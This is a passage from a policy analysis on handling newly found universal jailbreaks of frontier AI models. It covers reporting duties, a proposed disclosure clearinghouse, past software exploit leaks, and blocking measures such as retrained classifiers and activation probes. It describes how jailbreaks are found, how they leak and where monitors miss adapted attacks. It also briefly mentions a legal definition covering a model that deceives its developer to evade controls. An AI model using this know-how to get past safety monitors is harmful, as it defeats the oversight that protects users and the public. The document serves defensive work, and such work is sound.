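| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Probably not |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2028 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not, if the state defines the term as California does |

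The EU duty applies to the most capable general-purpose models. A serious incident is one that causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Companies that sign the voluntary code agree to report infrastructure disruption within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. They also give the EU's AI Office a report on why each model's risks are acceptable, and must revise it if they have reason to think the justification no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could be such a reason even if nobody has used it.

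California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model. The only case it covers without requiring an injury is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A jailbreak doesn't fit because the user, rather than the model, evades the controls. New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition that included critical failures of technical controls and might have covered a severe jailbreak, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

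Two other instruments add little duty to report a jailbreak that nobody has used. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report on a schedule of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days, but they must report a flaw only if it is being actively exploited. The Act also may not cover a model that runs only as an online service. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to notify anyone.

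None of these laws requires a developer to warn a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses belong in voluntary channels, because companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal report. That is plausible, but the Forum represents the companies that a stricter duty would bind, and there is still no public record of how quickly its members warn each other through voluntary channels. A narrow duty to report confirmed universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous fields would produce few reports and cover the cases where failing to report would do the most harm.

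### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Several researchers have proposed a permanent body to do this work. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes an early proposal for a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would track known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. The rationale was that flaws often carry over between systems with similar training data or designs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more detailed plan for jailbreaks. An independent organisation would check the identity of people who submit reports, grade the findings, and notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time under a limited embargo. It would host shared data for training classifiers, so that companies with small safety teams could benefit from the work of larger teams. Developers would jointly fund rewards for reports. After each embargo, the organisation would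 help finders publish, and it would release statistics on how long fixes took for each model.

No single developer has much reason to make sure its competitors are safe too, and such an organisation would solve that problem. But it would also put the most dangerous unfixed jailbreaks in one place, and the developers who pay for it could press for lenient grades. It could reduce the risk of storing the jailbreaks together by keeping only the grade and the list of recipients, and having the finder or first developer send the method directly to each company. Shared training data is harder to protect because many companies need continuing access to it.

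Creating the body would not guarantee action. According to *Policy Pulse*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne warned in July that the government's clearinghouse might collect information and hold meetings but then make no progress on the difficult work. Her warning applies equally to jailbreaks, since the body would have no power to make a company change its model.

### When a developer will not act

Companies often disagree about whether they have a problem. In July 2026 the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in six AI coding assistants that could trick users into approving dangerous changes to their files. *Policy Pulse* reported that Amazon, Cursor and Google had fixed it and that two smaller companies were still working on it. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was a vulnerability, although the company had independently added a relevant warning nine days before receiving the report. This was an ordinary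 software flaw, but a coordinator handling a jailbreak should expect a similar range of responses.

The coordinator can avoid arguing over labels by asking each company whether the technique still works on its current model and, if so, when it will no longer work. If a company disputes the finding, a government institute with access to the model can repeat the test.

Other developers should install their fixes as soon as they are ready, even if this gives attackers a hint they could use against a slower company. The coordinator can extend the embargo for a company that shows real progress, but each extra week increases the risk of exposure, and a company's failure to respond doesn't justify that risk.

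If a company still refuses, the coordinator can warn the cloud providers and large customers that offer its model. They can limit access, add their own checks or switch to another model for sensitive work without knowing the technique. The coordinator should also give the company, in writing, a date after which it will tell the public that the model remains vulnerable, and tell the finder the same date.

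## How secret exploits have leaked before

Software companies have long had to keep dangerous flaws secret while they prepare a fix, and some of their failures are well documented. Each of the four older cases below shows a different way a secret can get out. An October 2026 emergency involving the web programming language PHP combined several of them. By then, AI had already cut the time it takes to turn a hint or a patch into an attack.

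### Theft from a stockpile: EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files. According to *The Washington Post*, the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The newspaper reported that the agency warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, 28 days later, the WannaCry ransomware began using it to spread between computers.

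WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which run its hospitals. In June the NotPetya malware used the same exploit, among other methods, and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion.

Microsoft released its patch 59 days before WannaCry struck. The exploit had stayed secret long enough for Microsoft to fix the flaw, but many customers had not installed the fix. Faster patching would have prevented most of the harm, as would an earlier warning from the NSA, which could have told Microsoft about the flaw years before anyone stole the exploit.

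Attackers can also learn about a secret tool by watching someone use it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group known as Buckeye had used versions of other NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from traces of an NSA attack.

### A suspected leak from a partner: SharePoint

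Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft gives selected security companies early details of flaws so that their products can detect attacks as soon as the patch comes out. The programme came under suspicion after attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation.

A researcher demonstrated a SharePoint exploit at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, and the contest's organisers passed the details to Microsoft. Dustin Childs, who works for the organisers, told *The Register* that MAPP members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft later found that attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaws on 7 July, a day before the patch.

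The timing makes a leak plausible but does not prove one, since the attackers could have found the flaws themselves. The much larger wave of attacks that began on 18 July may also have had other causes. The first patch was incomplete, and another security company had announced on 14 July that it had reproduced the exploit. Microsoft began releasing stronger patches on 20 July. By then attackers had broken into many organisations, and the security company Eye Security eventually counted about 400 victims. They included the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

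Microsoft reviewed the programme and, in August, confirmed that it had restricted access for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. These companies no longer receive working attack code in advance and instead get a general written description when the patch comes out. Microsoft declined to discuss the state of its investigation. It had confirmed an earlier leak in 2012, when it expelled a Chinese member from the programme for disclosing confidential information about a Windows flaw.

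Microsoft could reduce the damage that one dishonest member can do by giving every member less detail, or by sharing the same detail only a day or two before the patch. Honest members would then have less time to build and test their detection. Microsoft could also make small, harmless changes to each recipient's copy, so that a leaked copy would identify its source. This would discourage leaks, though not prevent them, and would spare innocent members from suspicion.

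### Publication by mistake: PrintNightmare

On 29 June 2021, researchers at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, published an exploit for a flaw in the Windows printing service. They planned to present their work at a conference that summer and thought publication was safe because Microsoft had patched a printing flaw on 8 June. A team at another company had also just shown a video of an attack on the service. But Microsoft's patch fixed a different flaw, so the exploit still worked on fully patched machines.

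The researchers deleted the code within hours, but other people had already copied it. By 2 July Microsoft had confirmed that attackers were using the flaw, which became known as PrintNightmare. The company released its first emergency patches on 6 July, a week after the mistake. Ransomware gangs began using the exploit that summer. No reliable count of the victims exists.

Sangfor's researchers could have caught the error by running the exploit on a patched computer. They could also have asked Microsoft whether the June patch covered their finding, since two flaws in the same component can look alike to outsiders.

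### Clues in public code: Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in computer processors that let a program read data belonging to other programs. A Google researcher, Jann Horn, reported the problem to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the companies eventually set 9 January 2018 as the date to announce it. Several other researchers found one or both flaws independently in the meantime.

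Linux developers do most of their work in public, so they had to add a defence against Meltdown openly without explaining its purpose. Outsiders noticed that a large change, which would slow many computers down, was moving unusually fast over the Christmas holidays. On 26 December an AMD engineer proposed exempting his company's processors, and his explanation hinted at the flaw in Intel's. Bloggers and journalists had worked out much of the story by 2 January. On 3 January a researcher outside the embargo reported that he had reproduced the attack, and the companies went public that day, six days earlier than planned.

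The secret had lasted 216 days, and no major attack using the flaws followed, partly because they are hard to exploit. The main harm was to smaller cloud companies and operating system developers, who had been left out of the embargo and had to start work after the announcement. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed the US government's cyber response team before the news got out. A shorter embargo would have given outsiders less time to find the clues. When a case depends on public code, the coordinator can also assume that someone will work out the secret, and so have the announcement ready well before the planned date.

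### PHP2Shell: who knew and why

PHP runs on the servers of about 70 percent of websites. In 2024 one of its developers noticed the first signs of a serious flaw in how it handles memory. Nobody knew how to exploit it at the time, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing software. The security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on a repair. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the resulting delay "a structural failure".

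On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it 13 days later. The problem and a related flaw became known as PHP2Shell, which let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

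The PHP project then had to tell far more people than most software makers would. It publishes source code, but most users get PHP in packages from Linux distributors and other companies. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) is an engineer's account of how the team worked with these distributors, large cloud hosts and companies that sell web firewalls, which block suspicious traffic before it reaches a site. Close to 100 vendors took part in the embargo. At the illustrative leak rate used earlier, a group that size would have about a 5 percent chance of a leak each day.

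### How the PHP secret got out

The project planned to release the patches on 22 October. Most of the failures came in the last week (times are in UTC).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | An original finder tells the software company Chainguard that something is coming in PHP |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official identifiers begin to circulate on forums and social media |
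| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time of the PHP project's release, a day earlier than first planned |

The identifiers came out in a post on the forum Hacker News. According to Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, the post also described the type of flaw, claimed it affected versions going back to PHP 5, and gave its severity as 10.0, when the real score was 9.2. The post contained no technical details. A security company then confirmed the identifiers were real, and an independent researcher worked out the version numbers of the coming releases from the project's public test versions.

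Even a small hint can be enough for someone with a strong AI model. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said his company found the same flaw on the night it heard something was coming, using its own tools, a frontier model and a basic prompt (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). It received the full details only the next day. His account fits with Calif and OpenAI separately reaching the same root cause in August.

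The video revealed more than the identifiers did because it showed the exploit working against real targets. Calif deleted it, but *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that copies spread. The PHP Foundation said the video had "accelerated development" of exploits (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The Foundation had already brought the release forward by a day. It did not release immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to install it.

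### Was Chainguard right to release early?

Chainguard broke the embargo more than six hours before the planned release. Lorenc justified this by saying that his company had found and exploited the flaw with little effort, that much about it was already public, and that several security vendors in the group had confirmed attacks in the wild. He argued that disclosure guidelines allow an early release in that situation. He also pointed out that anyone could use the fixed software, including non-customers.

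Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had seen only people probing the flaw and trying to exploit it, and that nobody had confirmed a success. He said Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. Lorenc said he had notified the group immediately, but it is unclear exactly whom he told.

Both men have evidence for their positions. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon first saw attacks four days before the patches came out, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts. But the PHP Foundation had found no working exploit in circulation by the time of the release. As Barnes argues, an embargo would never last if it ended whenever somebody started probing.

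Chainguard's release protected the people who installed its software that morning, but it also let attackers study the fix while everyone else waited for theirs. If Lorenc believed the embargo had failed, he could have pressed the whole group to release together sooner. The PHP team had publicly reserved the right to release early if details came out or attacks began, but the team and Chainguard had no shared understanding of what counted as an attack.

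### What happened after the patches

Governments told organisations to prepare for immediate patching, and the European Union's cybersecurity team advised those who could not patch quickly to consider disconnecting exposed applications from public networks. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare had received enough information to prepare rules before release day, which helped protect sites slow to patch.

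Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that large-scale activity began soon after the patches came out. Even so, Whittaker (2026) judged on 30 October, in *PHP had a rough week for security*, that defenders had largely averted a wave of hacked websites.

It is hard to tell how much the precautions helped, because the exploit may also have been difficult to use. Volker Dusch, the engineer who handled much of the PHP team's communication, checked several exploits that people were showing off on social media and found that they worked only on specially modified systems. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. But site owners had to decide within hours, and a video of the exploit working on real targets was a good reason for an organisation with sensitive data to go offline for a day.

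The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive the patches. A scan had found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that the project no longer updates, although the team helped others adapt the fix for some old versions. In late October the project disclosed a third flaw, which was much harder to exploit. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the project left the repair to a routine release. On 19 November it patched seven more critical flaws. One of them existed because the first PHP2Shell fix was incomplete, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

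The PHP project's best chance to avoid all this was in 2024, when almost nobody knew about the flaw. Its security team is now moving to majority decisions so that one disagreement can't delay a fix for months. Calif could have kept its video away from anything connected to a publishing account until after the release. The finders could also have said nothing to anyone outside the agreed list of recipients, since Chainguard needed only a hint.

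### Embargoed details in AI services

Many people now use AI tools to work on secret flaws, which gives details another way to leak. The PHP team used an OpenAI model to validate reports and exploits. Nothing suggests that this caused the October leak, but it shows that sending such material to an AI company is now a normal part of security work.

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer, asked on a security mailing list whether AI services might learn embargoed details from their users and repeat them to others. Dahlman (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that many services do train on non-business users' data by default. But embargoes on that list last at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a major model, and he thought even 90 days was probably too short for this to be the main concern. A jailbreak embargo may last longer than 90 days if it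 has to hold until the slowest developer is ready, so the risk deserves more attention in that case.

Dahlman worried more about the tools people use to reach the models. He quoted the maker of the coding tool Cursor as saying that its agent could read files without asking for confirmation. A developer who keeps a secret report on the same computer could therefore accidentally send it to an outside service. Neither he nor Stanley gave an example of a flaw that had leaked this way. In 2025, however, some private ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results because users had chosen a sharing option without realising what it did. OpenAI removed the option.

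Stanley suggested that maintainers avoid using AI when they write fixes for embargoed flaws. That would slow them down while attackers kept using AI. A compromise is to use a model on an isolated machine, or a business account whose terms rule out training on the data and limit how long the provider keeps it. The secret files should be stored separately, where no other AI tool can read them.

### From patch to attack

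A public patch also gives information away, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, find the lines that changed and work out what was wrong with them. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Dusch observed that anyone can now turn a patch, or even the finished program without its source code, into an exploit much faster.

Attackers were already exploiting flaws faster before the latest AI models arrived. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018 and 2019 but only 5 days in 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, found that about 32 percent of those it listed in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they became public. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah et al., 2025) describes AI agents that recreated published flaws and produced working exploits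 for 51 percent of the 841 tested, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw.

In prominent cases in 2026, the gap was a matter of hours:

| Software | Made public | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Magento, used for online shops | 23 March | Attacks within hours |
| WordPress, used for websites | 17 July | Public exploit tools within hours, and scanning for vulnerable sites immediately afterwards |
| PHP | 21 October | Attempts four days before the patch, and mass activity shortly after it |

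MacDonald's *Magento PolyShell* describes the Magento case, and Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* describes the WordPress case. These cases are not typical, because attackers focus on severe flaws in popular software and never exploit most flaws. In the Magento case, attackers also had a detailed public analysis to work from. But a flaw serious enough to need an embargo is likely to attract the same attention, so defenders should plan on having only hours to respond.

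Most organisations cannot patch that fast. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that the credit rating company Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. This is why the companies described in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) tried to keep everything secret until the patches were available.

### Which failures carry over to jailbreaks

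Slow patching let WannaCry spread, but this problem is mostly absent from hosted AI models. A block on a hosted model also reveals less than a software patch, because attackers cannot download the old and new safeguards and compare them. They can see only that certain requests have stopped working, and to learn more they have to send further requests, which the developer can watch for. A corrected open-weight model reveals more, since attackers can test it side by side with the old one.

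Theft is as much a danger for jailbreaks as it was for EternalBlue. Developers, testing companies and bounty programmes keep collections of techniques, and a thief who copied a collection could get many working methods. A team can reduce the damage by deleting full prompts it no longer needs and storing the rest outside its ordinary chat and email.

Partners could leak a jailbreak in the same way, and Microsoft's remedy of withholding working attack code suits jailbreaks well. When several developers need the full prompt, the coordinator can give each a slightly different wording and record who received which version.

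Accidentally publishing a jailbreak would probably do more harm than accidentally publishing PHP2Shell did. The Calif video showed that an exploit worked, but viewers still had to build one, and many of the versions that later circulated did nothing on a normal system. A jailbreak can be a few paragraphs of plain text that work for anyone who pastes them into a chat window. A video that shows the screen for a few seconds may reveal the whole method, and one person can send it to thousands in a single message. Deleting the original, as Calif and the Sangfor researchers did, would achieve very little.

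Hints are dangerous for the same reason. Chainguard used a strong model and a basic prompt to find a flaw that had gone unfixed for two years. A post announcing a universal jailbreak for a named model could lead people to search for it in a similar way, using automated tools to try thousands of prompts. Nobody should therefore advertise an unfixed finding to promote a talk or a product.

A dispute like the one over Chainguard would be easier to settle for a hosted model, because the developer can search its records to see whether anyone has used the technique successfully. If several developers are involved, each can see only its own records. Before they receive the method, they can agree in writing on what evidence would end the embargo, who decides this and how quickly everyone must then deploy a block. Developers of hosted models could have a temporary block ready to deploy from the first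 day of the embargo, whereas PHP's distributors could not all be ready on the morning of 21 October.

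## Blocking the technique on a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model can usually hinder a new technique within hours, but the fastest measures are crude and disrupt ordinary users. A precise block takes weeks. It makes sense to start with a crude measure and remove it once a more precise one is ready.

### The measures in order of speed

Developers rarely publish how long the quick measures take, so the first four times in the table are estimates. The last two come from documented cases.

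| Measure | Time needed | What it stops | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts | Minutes to hours | Attackers the developer has identified | Innocent people who share an account lose access |
| Limit features or rates | Hours | Attacks that need a particular tool or very many requests | Everyone loses the feature or has to wait |
| Send suspect requests to a weaker model | Hours, if the routing exists | Access to the strongest model's abilities | Some harmless requests get worse answers |
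| Tighten the classifier's threshold | Hours to a day | Attacks that already get a fairly high score | More false positives |
| Retrain the classifier | Two to several weeks | The technique and its close variants | New false positives near the blocked topic |
| Retrain the model | Several weeks or more | Many techniques, including some that nobody has reported | Later releases and some needless refusals |

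A developer can suspend accounts quickly once it has identified them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also lists gentler steps, such as closer monitoring, stricter blocking and removing access to advanced biology or cybersecurity functions. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can label each end user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one person without shutting down the whole product. But a banned attacker can open a new account, and suspensions don't stop people the developer hasn't noticed.

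Usage limits work on attackers the developer can't identify. OpenAI expects serious help with a cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so a cap on long automated sessions would hinder attackers, but it would also hinder programmers who leave an AI agent running for hours. Rate limits also slow the search for new jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that testers found one serious weakness in its newest classifiers in about 198,000 attempts.

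Sending a suspect request to a weaker model gives the user an answer instead of a refusal, and an attacker gains less even if the jailbreak also works on that model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch figure that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no such fallback. The safeguards affect people who work close to the blocked topics much more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they cut Fable 5's score on a graduate-level science test from 93.18 to 55.56 percent.

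A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer blocks requests that score above a threshold. The developer can lower the threshold by changing a setting. This catches more attacks, but it doesn't stop a technique that makes harmful requests score like harmless ones.

Retraining the classifier can block such a technique. Anthropic took about two weeks in June to do this for one narrow method and, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), several weeks to rework the much broader biology classifier. OpenAI gave four outside testing organisations access to GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June and had addressed all their findings by the launch about five weeks later. Both companies now have staff on call around the clock to handle new reports, which shortens the wait before this work begins.

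Retraining the model takes longest and has the widest effect. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the model's protections. Astra then refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retraining can also improve one aspect of a model's behavior while weakening another. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9 percent of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7 percent for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe responses to the most dangerous biology requests fell from 95.8 to 94.3 percent. OpenAI trains the model separately from its classifiers so that a technique that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

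### Training a classifier from a few examples

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed that developers learn to block each new class of jailbreak after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a defence that resists every attack. They tested the idea on three models with six known jailbreak strategies. They gave each defence one or a few successful examples of every strategy, then attacked it with new prompts of the same kind and with unseen variants of the strategies, which an attacker might try after being blocked.

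The best of the five defences was a retrained classifier that reads the user's prompt. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6 percent on familiar kinds of attack and by 93.6 percent on unseen variants, while refusing only slightly more harmless requests than before. Another defence, text-matching rules written by a language model, also did well on familiar kinds of attack but lost much more of its effect on unseen variants.

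A developer can adapt a classifier in six steps:

1. Generate variants. A language model studies the reported attack and writes many similar prompts that ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues made up to 1,000 attempts per strategy.
2. Label them. Some variants will fail, and a conversation that starts with a harmful request may continue with a harmless refusal. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, therefore had an AI judge label conversations passage by passage, using a fixed set of policy questions. If the answers pointed both ways, the passage stayed unlabelled.
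3. Add harmless look-alikes, so that the classifier doesn't simply learn to block a topic or a style of writing. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used questions about famous past breaches, and long conversations that seem to be leading up to an attack but never get there.
4. Retrain the classifier on the new examples together with older ones, so that it keeps catching earlier attacks.
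5. Test it on variants held back from training and on ordinary traffic, then set the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. In an emergency, a few hours would still reveal gross errors.
6. Release it, and watch how many requests it blocks and what users complain about.

In *Rapid Response*, generating the full set of variants cut the share of attacks that got past the best defence from 12 percent to about 1.3 percent, averaged over both kinds of attack. But the variants are themselves working jailbreaks, so a team has to guard all of them as closely as the original prompt and should generate them on a model it runs itself.

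This method may work less well in practice. The six strategies were already public, and the researchers designed the unseen variants themselves. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer responds may design attacks around that response. The method also assumes that the first few successes do limited harm, which may not be true if a single answer is dangerous enough.

Developers have since automated more of the search for examples. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built an agent that attacks a model and adjusts its tactics based on the responses. Within 256 tries per task, it got the company's Beam model to help with 84 of 100 harmful cyber tasks, compared with 54 for an older automated method. This agent and outside suppliers provided more than a million labelled passages for training. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.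 The best one it found initially let the model solve 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, but none after OpenAI used the finding to improve them.

### Classifiers that read a model's internal activity

Early classifiers judged the user's request and the model's answer separately, so an attacker could disguise the answer to look harmless when read without the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the request check with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together while the model is writing. Testers then found 0.0089 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, down from 0.0187, but the checks cost 50 percent more to run.

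Most of that cost disappears if the classifier reuses work the model has already done. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In its simplest form it calculates

score = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. On one 27-billion-parameter model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. Single tokens can produce misleading spikes, so Cunningham and colleagues average the result over neighbouring tokens.

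Their full system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, has two stages. A probe scores every exchange, and if the score is high enough, a separate classifier scores the exchange too. The final score is a weighted average of both. In December 2025 the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers had refused 0.38 percent. The probe can be oversensitive because the second stage clears about 99 percent of the exchanges the probe flags. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

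OpenAI uses probes to monitor the internal activations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra as they answer. If the activations indicate that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check reviews the content, then either blocks the rest or lets the answer continue. A second system sorts all conversations by topic and sends those about biology or cybersecurity to a reasoning model, which can block a response. On a deliberately difficult test set, the layered monitoring caught 94.8 percent of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6 percent of high-risk cybersecurity cases.

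Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini check prompts for cyberattacks. The probes decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones, about 8 percent, to a larger model. This combination made fewer errors than either part alone. Very long prompts were the main difficulty. Two older probe designs missed 88 and 99 percent of the attacks in them, while the new design missed 3 percent. But the new design still missed 42 percent of attacks that an AI model had rewritten to look innocent, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

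Reflection AI's probe also tracks earlier parts of a conversation. With both set to flag no more than 5 percent of a difficult set of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages and a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7 percent. When the company replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the probe reduced their success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. The 0.56 percent figure counts an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer, when a user might already have received most of the text. Pausing the answer, as OpenAI does, deals with this but delays answers for harmless users.

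Probes help with containment because they use so little compute that a developer can check every token of every conversation. But each probe works only with the model it was trained on, so if a new technique affects five models, the developer may have to train five probes.

### The safety margin

Developers also block some requests they believe are harmless, a band that Anthropic calls the safety margin. An attacker who made a harmful request look slightly more innocent would otherwise get an answer, but the altered request may still fall within the margin and yield little of use.

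Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 wider than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, the classifiers block a large fraction of the low-risk requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow. In biology, they blocked almost everything at launch, including everyday health questions. Anthropic reasoned that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. On 7 August, it introduced a more precise classifier that cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go there. Anthropic again chose a wide cyber margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, but said there were fewer false positives than with Fable 5 at launch.

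For a newly reported jailbreak, the team can likewise widen the margin of blocked requests around the affected topic on the first day, then narrow it when the retrained classifier is ready. It should set a date to review the wider block, because a temporary block can easily become permanent if nobody has to justify it.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

When attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the malicious requests blocks 990 of them. If it also blocks 0.1 percent of the harmless requests, that adds about 100,000, so only about one blocked request in a hundred is an attack.

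The table compares this setting with two invented alternatives for the same classifier.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged | Attacks missed per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 10,000 |
| Medium | 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 100,000 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 1% | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Moving from the loose setting to medium stops 90 more attacks and blocks 90,000 more harmless requests, or 1,000 for each extra attack stopped. Moving from medium to strict stops only nine more attacks and blocks 100,000 more harmless requests for each of them. The medium setting is therefore the best of the three if missing one attack is between 1,000 and 100,000 times as bad as blocking one harmless request.

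The general rule is to block a request when its chance of being malicious exceeds C ÷ (H + C), where H is the harm from a missed attack and C is the harm from wrongly blocking a legitimate request. If H is 10,000 times C, the developer should block anything with more than about a 1-in-10,000 chance of being an attack. It can therefore be rational to block many requests that are almost certainly harmless. The threshold should move during a response as H and C change. A severe jailbreak raises H and a good fallback model lowers C, and either change justifies a stricter threshold.

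When choosing thresholds, Google DeepMind's researchers gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. These weights apply to rates, and ordinary requests far outnumber attacks. With the traffic in the example, one percentage point of false positives is a million requests and one percentage point of missed attacks is ten attacks, so the weighting counts one missed attack as heavily as 10,000 wrongly blocked requests.

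The 99 percent in the example is an average over the attacks in the classifier's test set, and the classifier may catch almost none of the attempts that use a new technique. The ten misses may then all come from one person who has found a disguise that works every time. A stricter threshold blocks few of that person's attempts, but training the classifier on a few examples of the disguise may block many more.

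### Who bears the cost

False positives are most likely to affect people who repair software or study diseases. If 1 percent of the requests in the example concern computer security and all the false positives fall among them, the classifier wrongly blocks one in ten of those requests. Google DeepMind's chosen probe showed a similar disparity, wrongly flagging 0.7 percent of ordinary coding requests, 6.7 percent of short harmless security questions and 11.5 percent of longer harmless conversations about security.

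Because of this, a developer shouldn't ban people automatically for a few flagged requests. Staff can't check every flag by hand either, since 100,000 flags a day at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. Patterns across an account are better evidence, but a security engineer's harmless work can produce them too.

OpenAI and Anthropic try to reduce the burden through vetted access. Users who prove their identity and the purpose of their work get safeguards that block less. OpenAI runs separate programmes for cybersecurity and biology, and neither permits the most dangerous kinds of help. People with an employer who can vouch for them qualify more easily than independent researchers or students. OpenAI is also restricting access in places it considers high-risk.

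Users should at least know when a safeguard has affected their answer. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic announced that it would silently weaken answers to certain requests about developing frontier AI models, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Willison (2026) criticised the plan and believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. Silence makes it harder for an attacker to test a block. But in a service with 100 million requests a day, 0.03 percent is 30,000 answers, and a user whose request was wrongly flagged may rely on a weakened answer. A visible fallback is better for all but the most dangerous techniques.

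### Abuse of fine-tuning services

A customer who abuses a fine-tuning service gets a copy of the model that refuses less than the original. A better prompt classifier may not be enough, because the customer no longer needs an unusual prompt.

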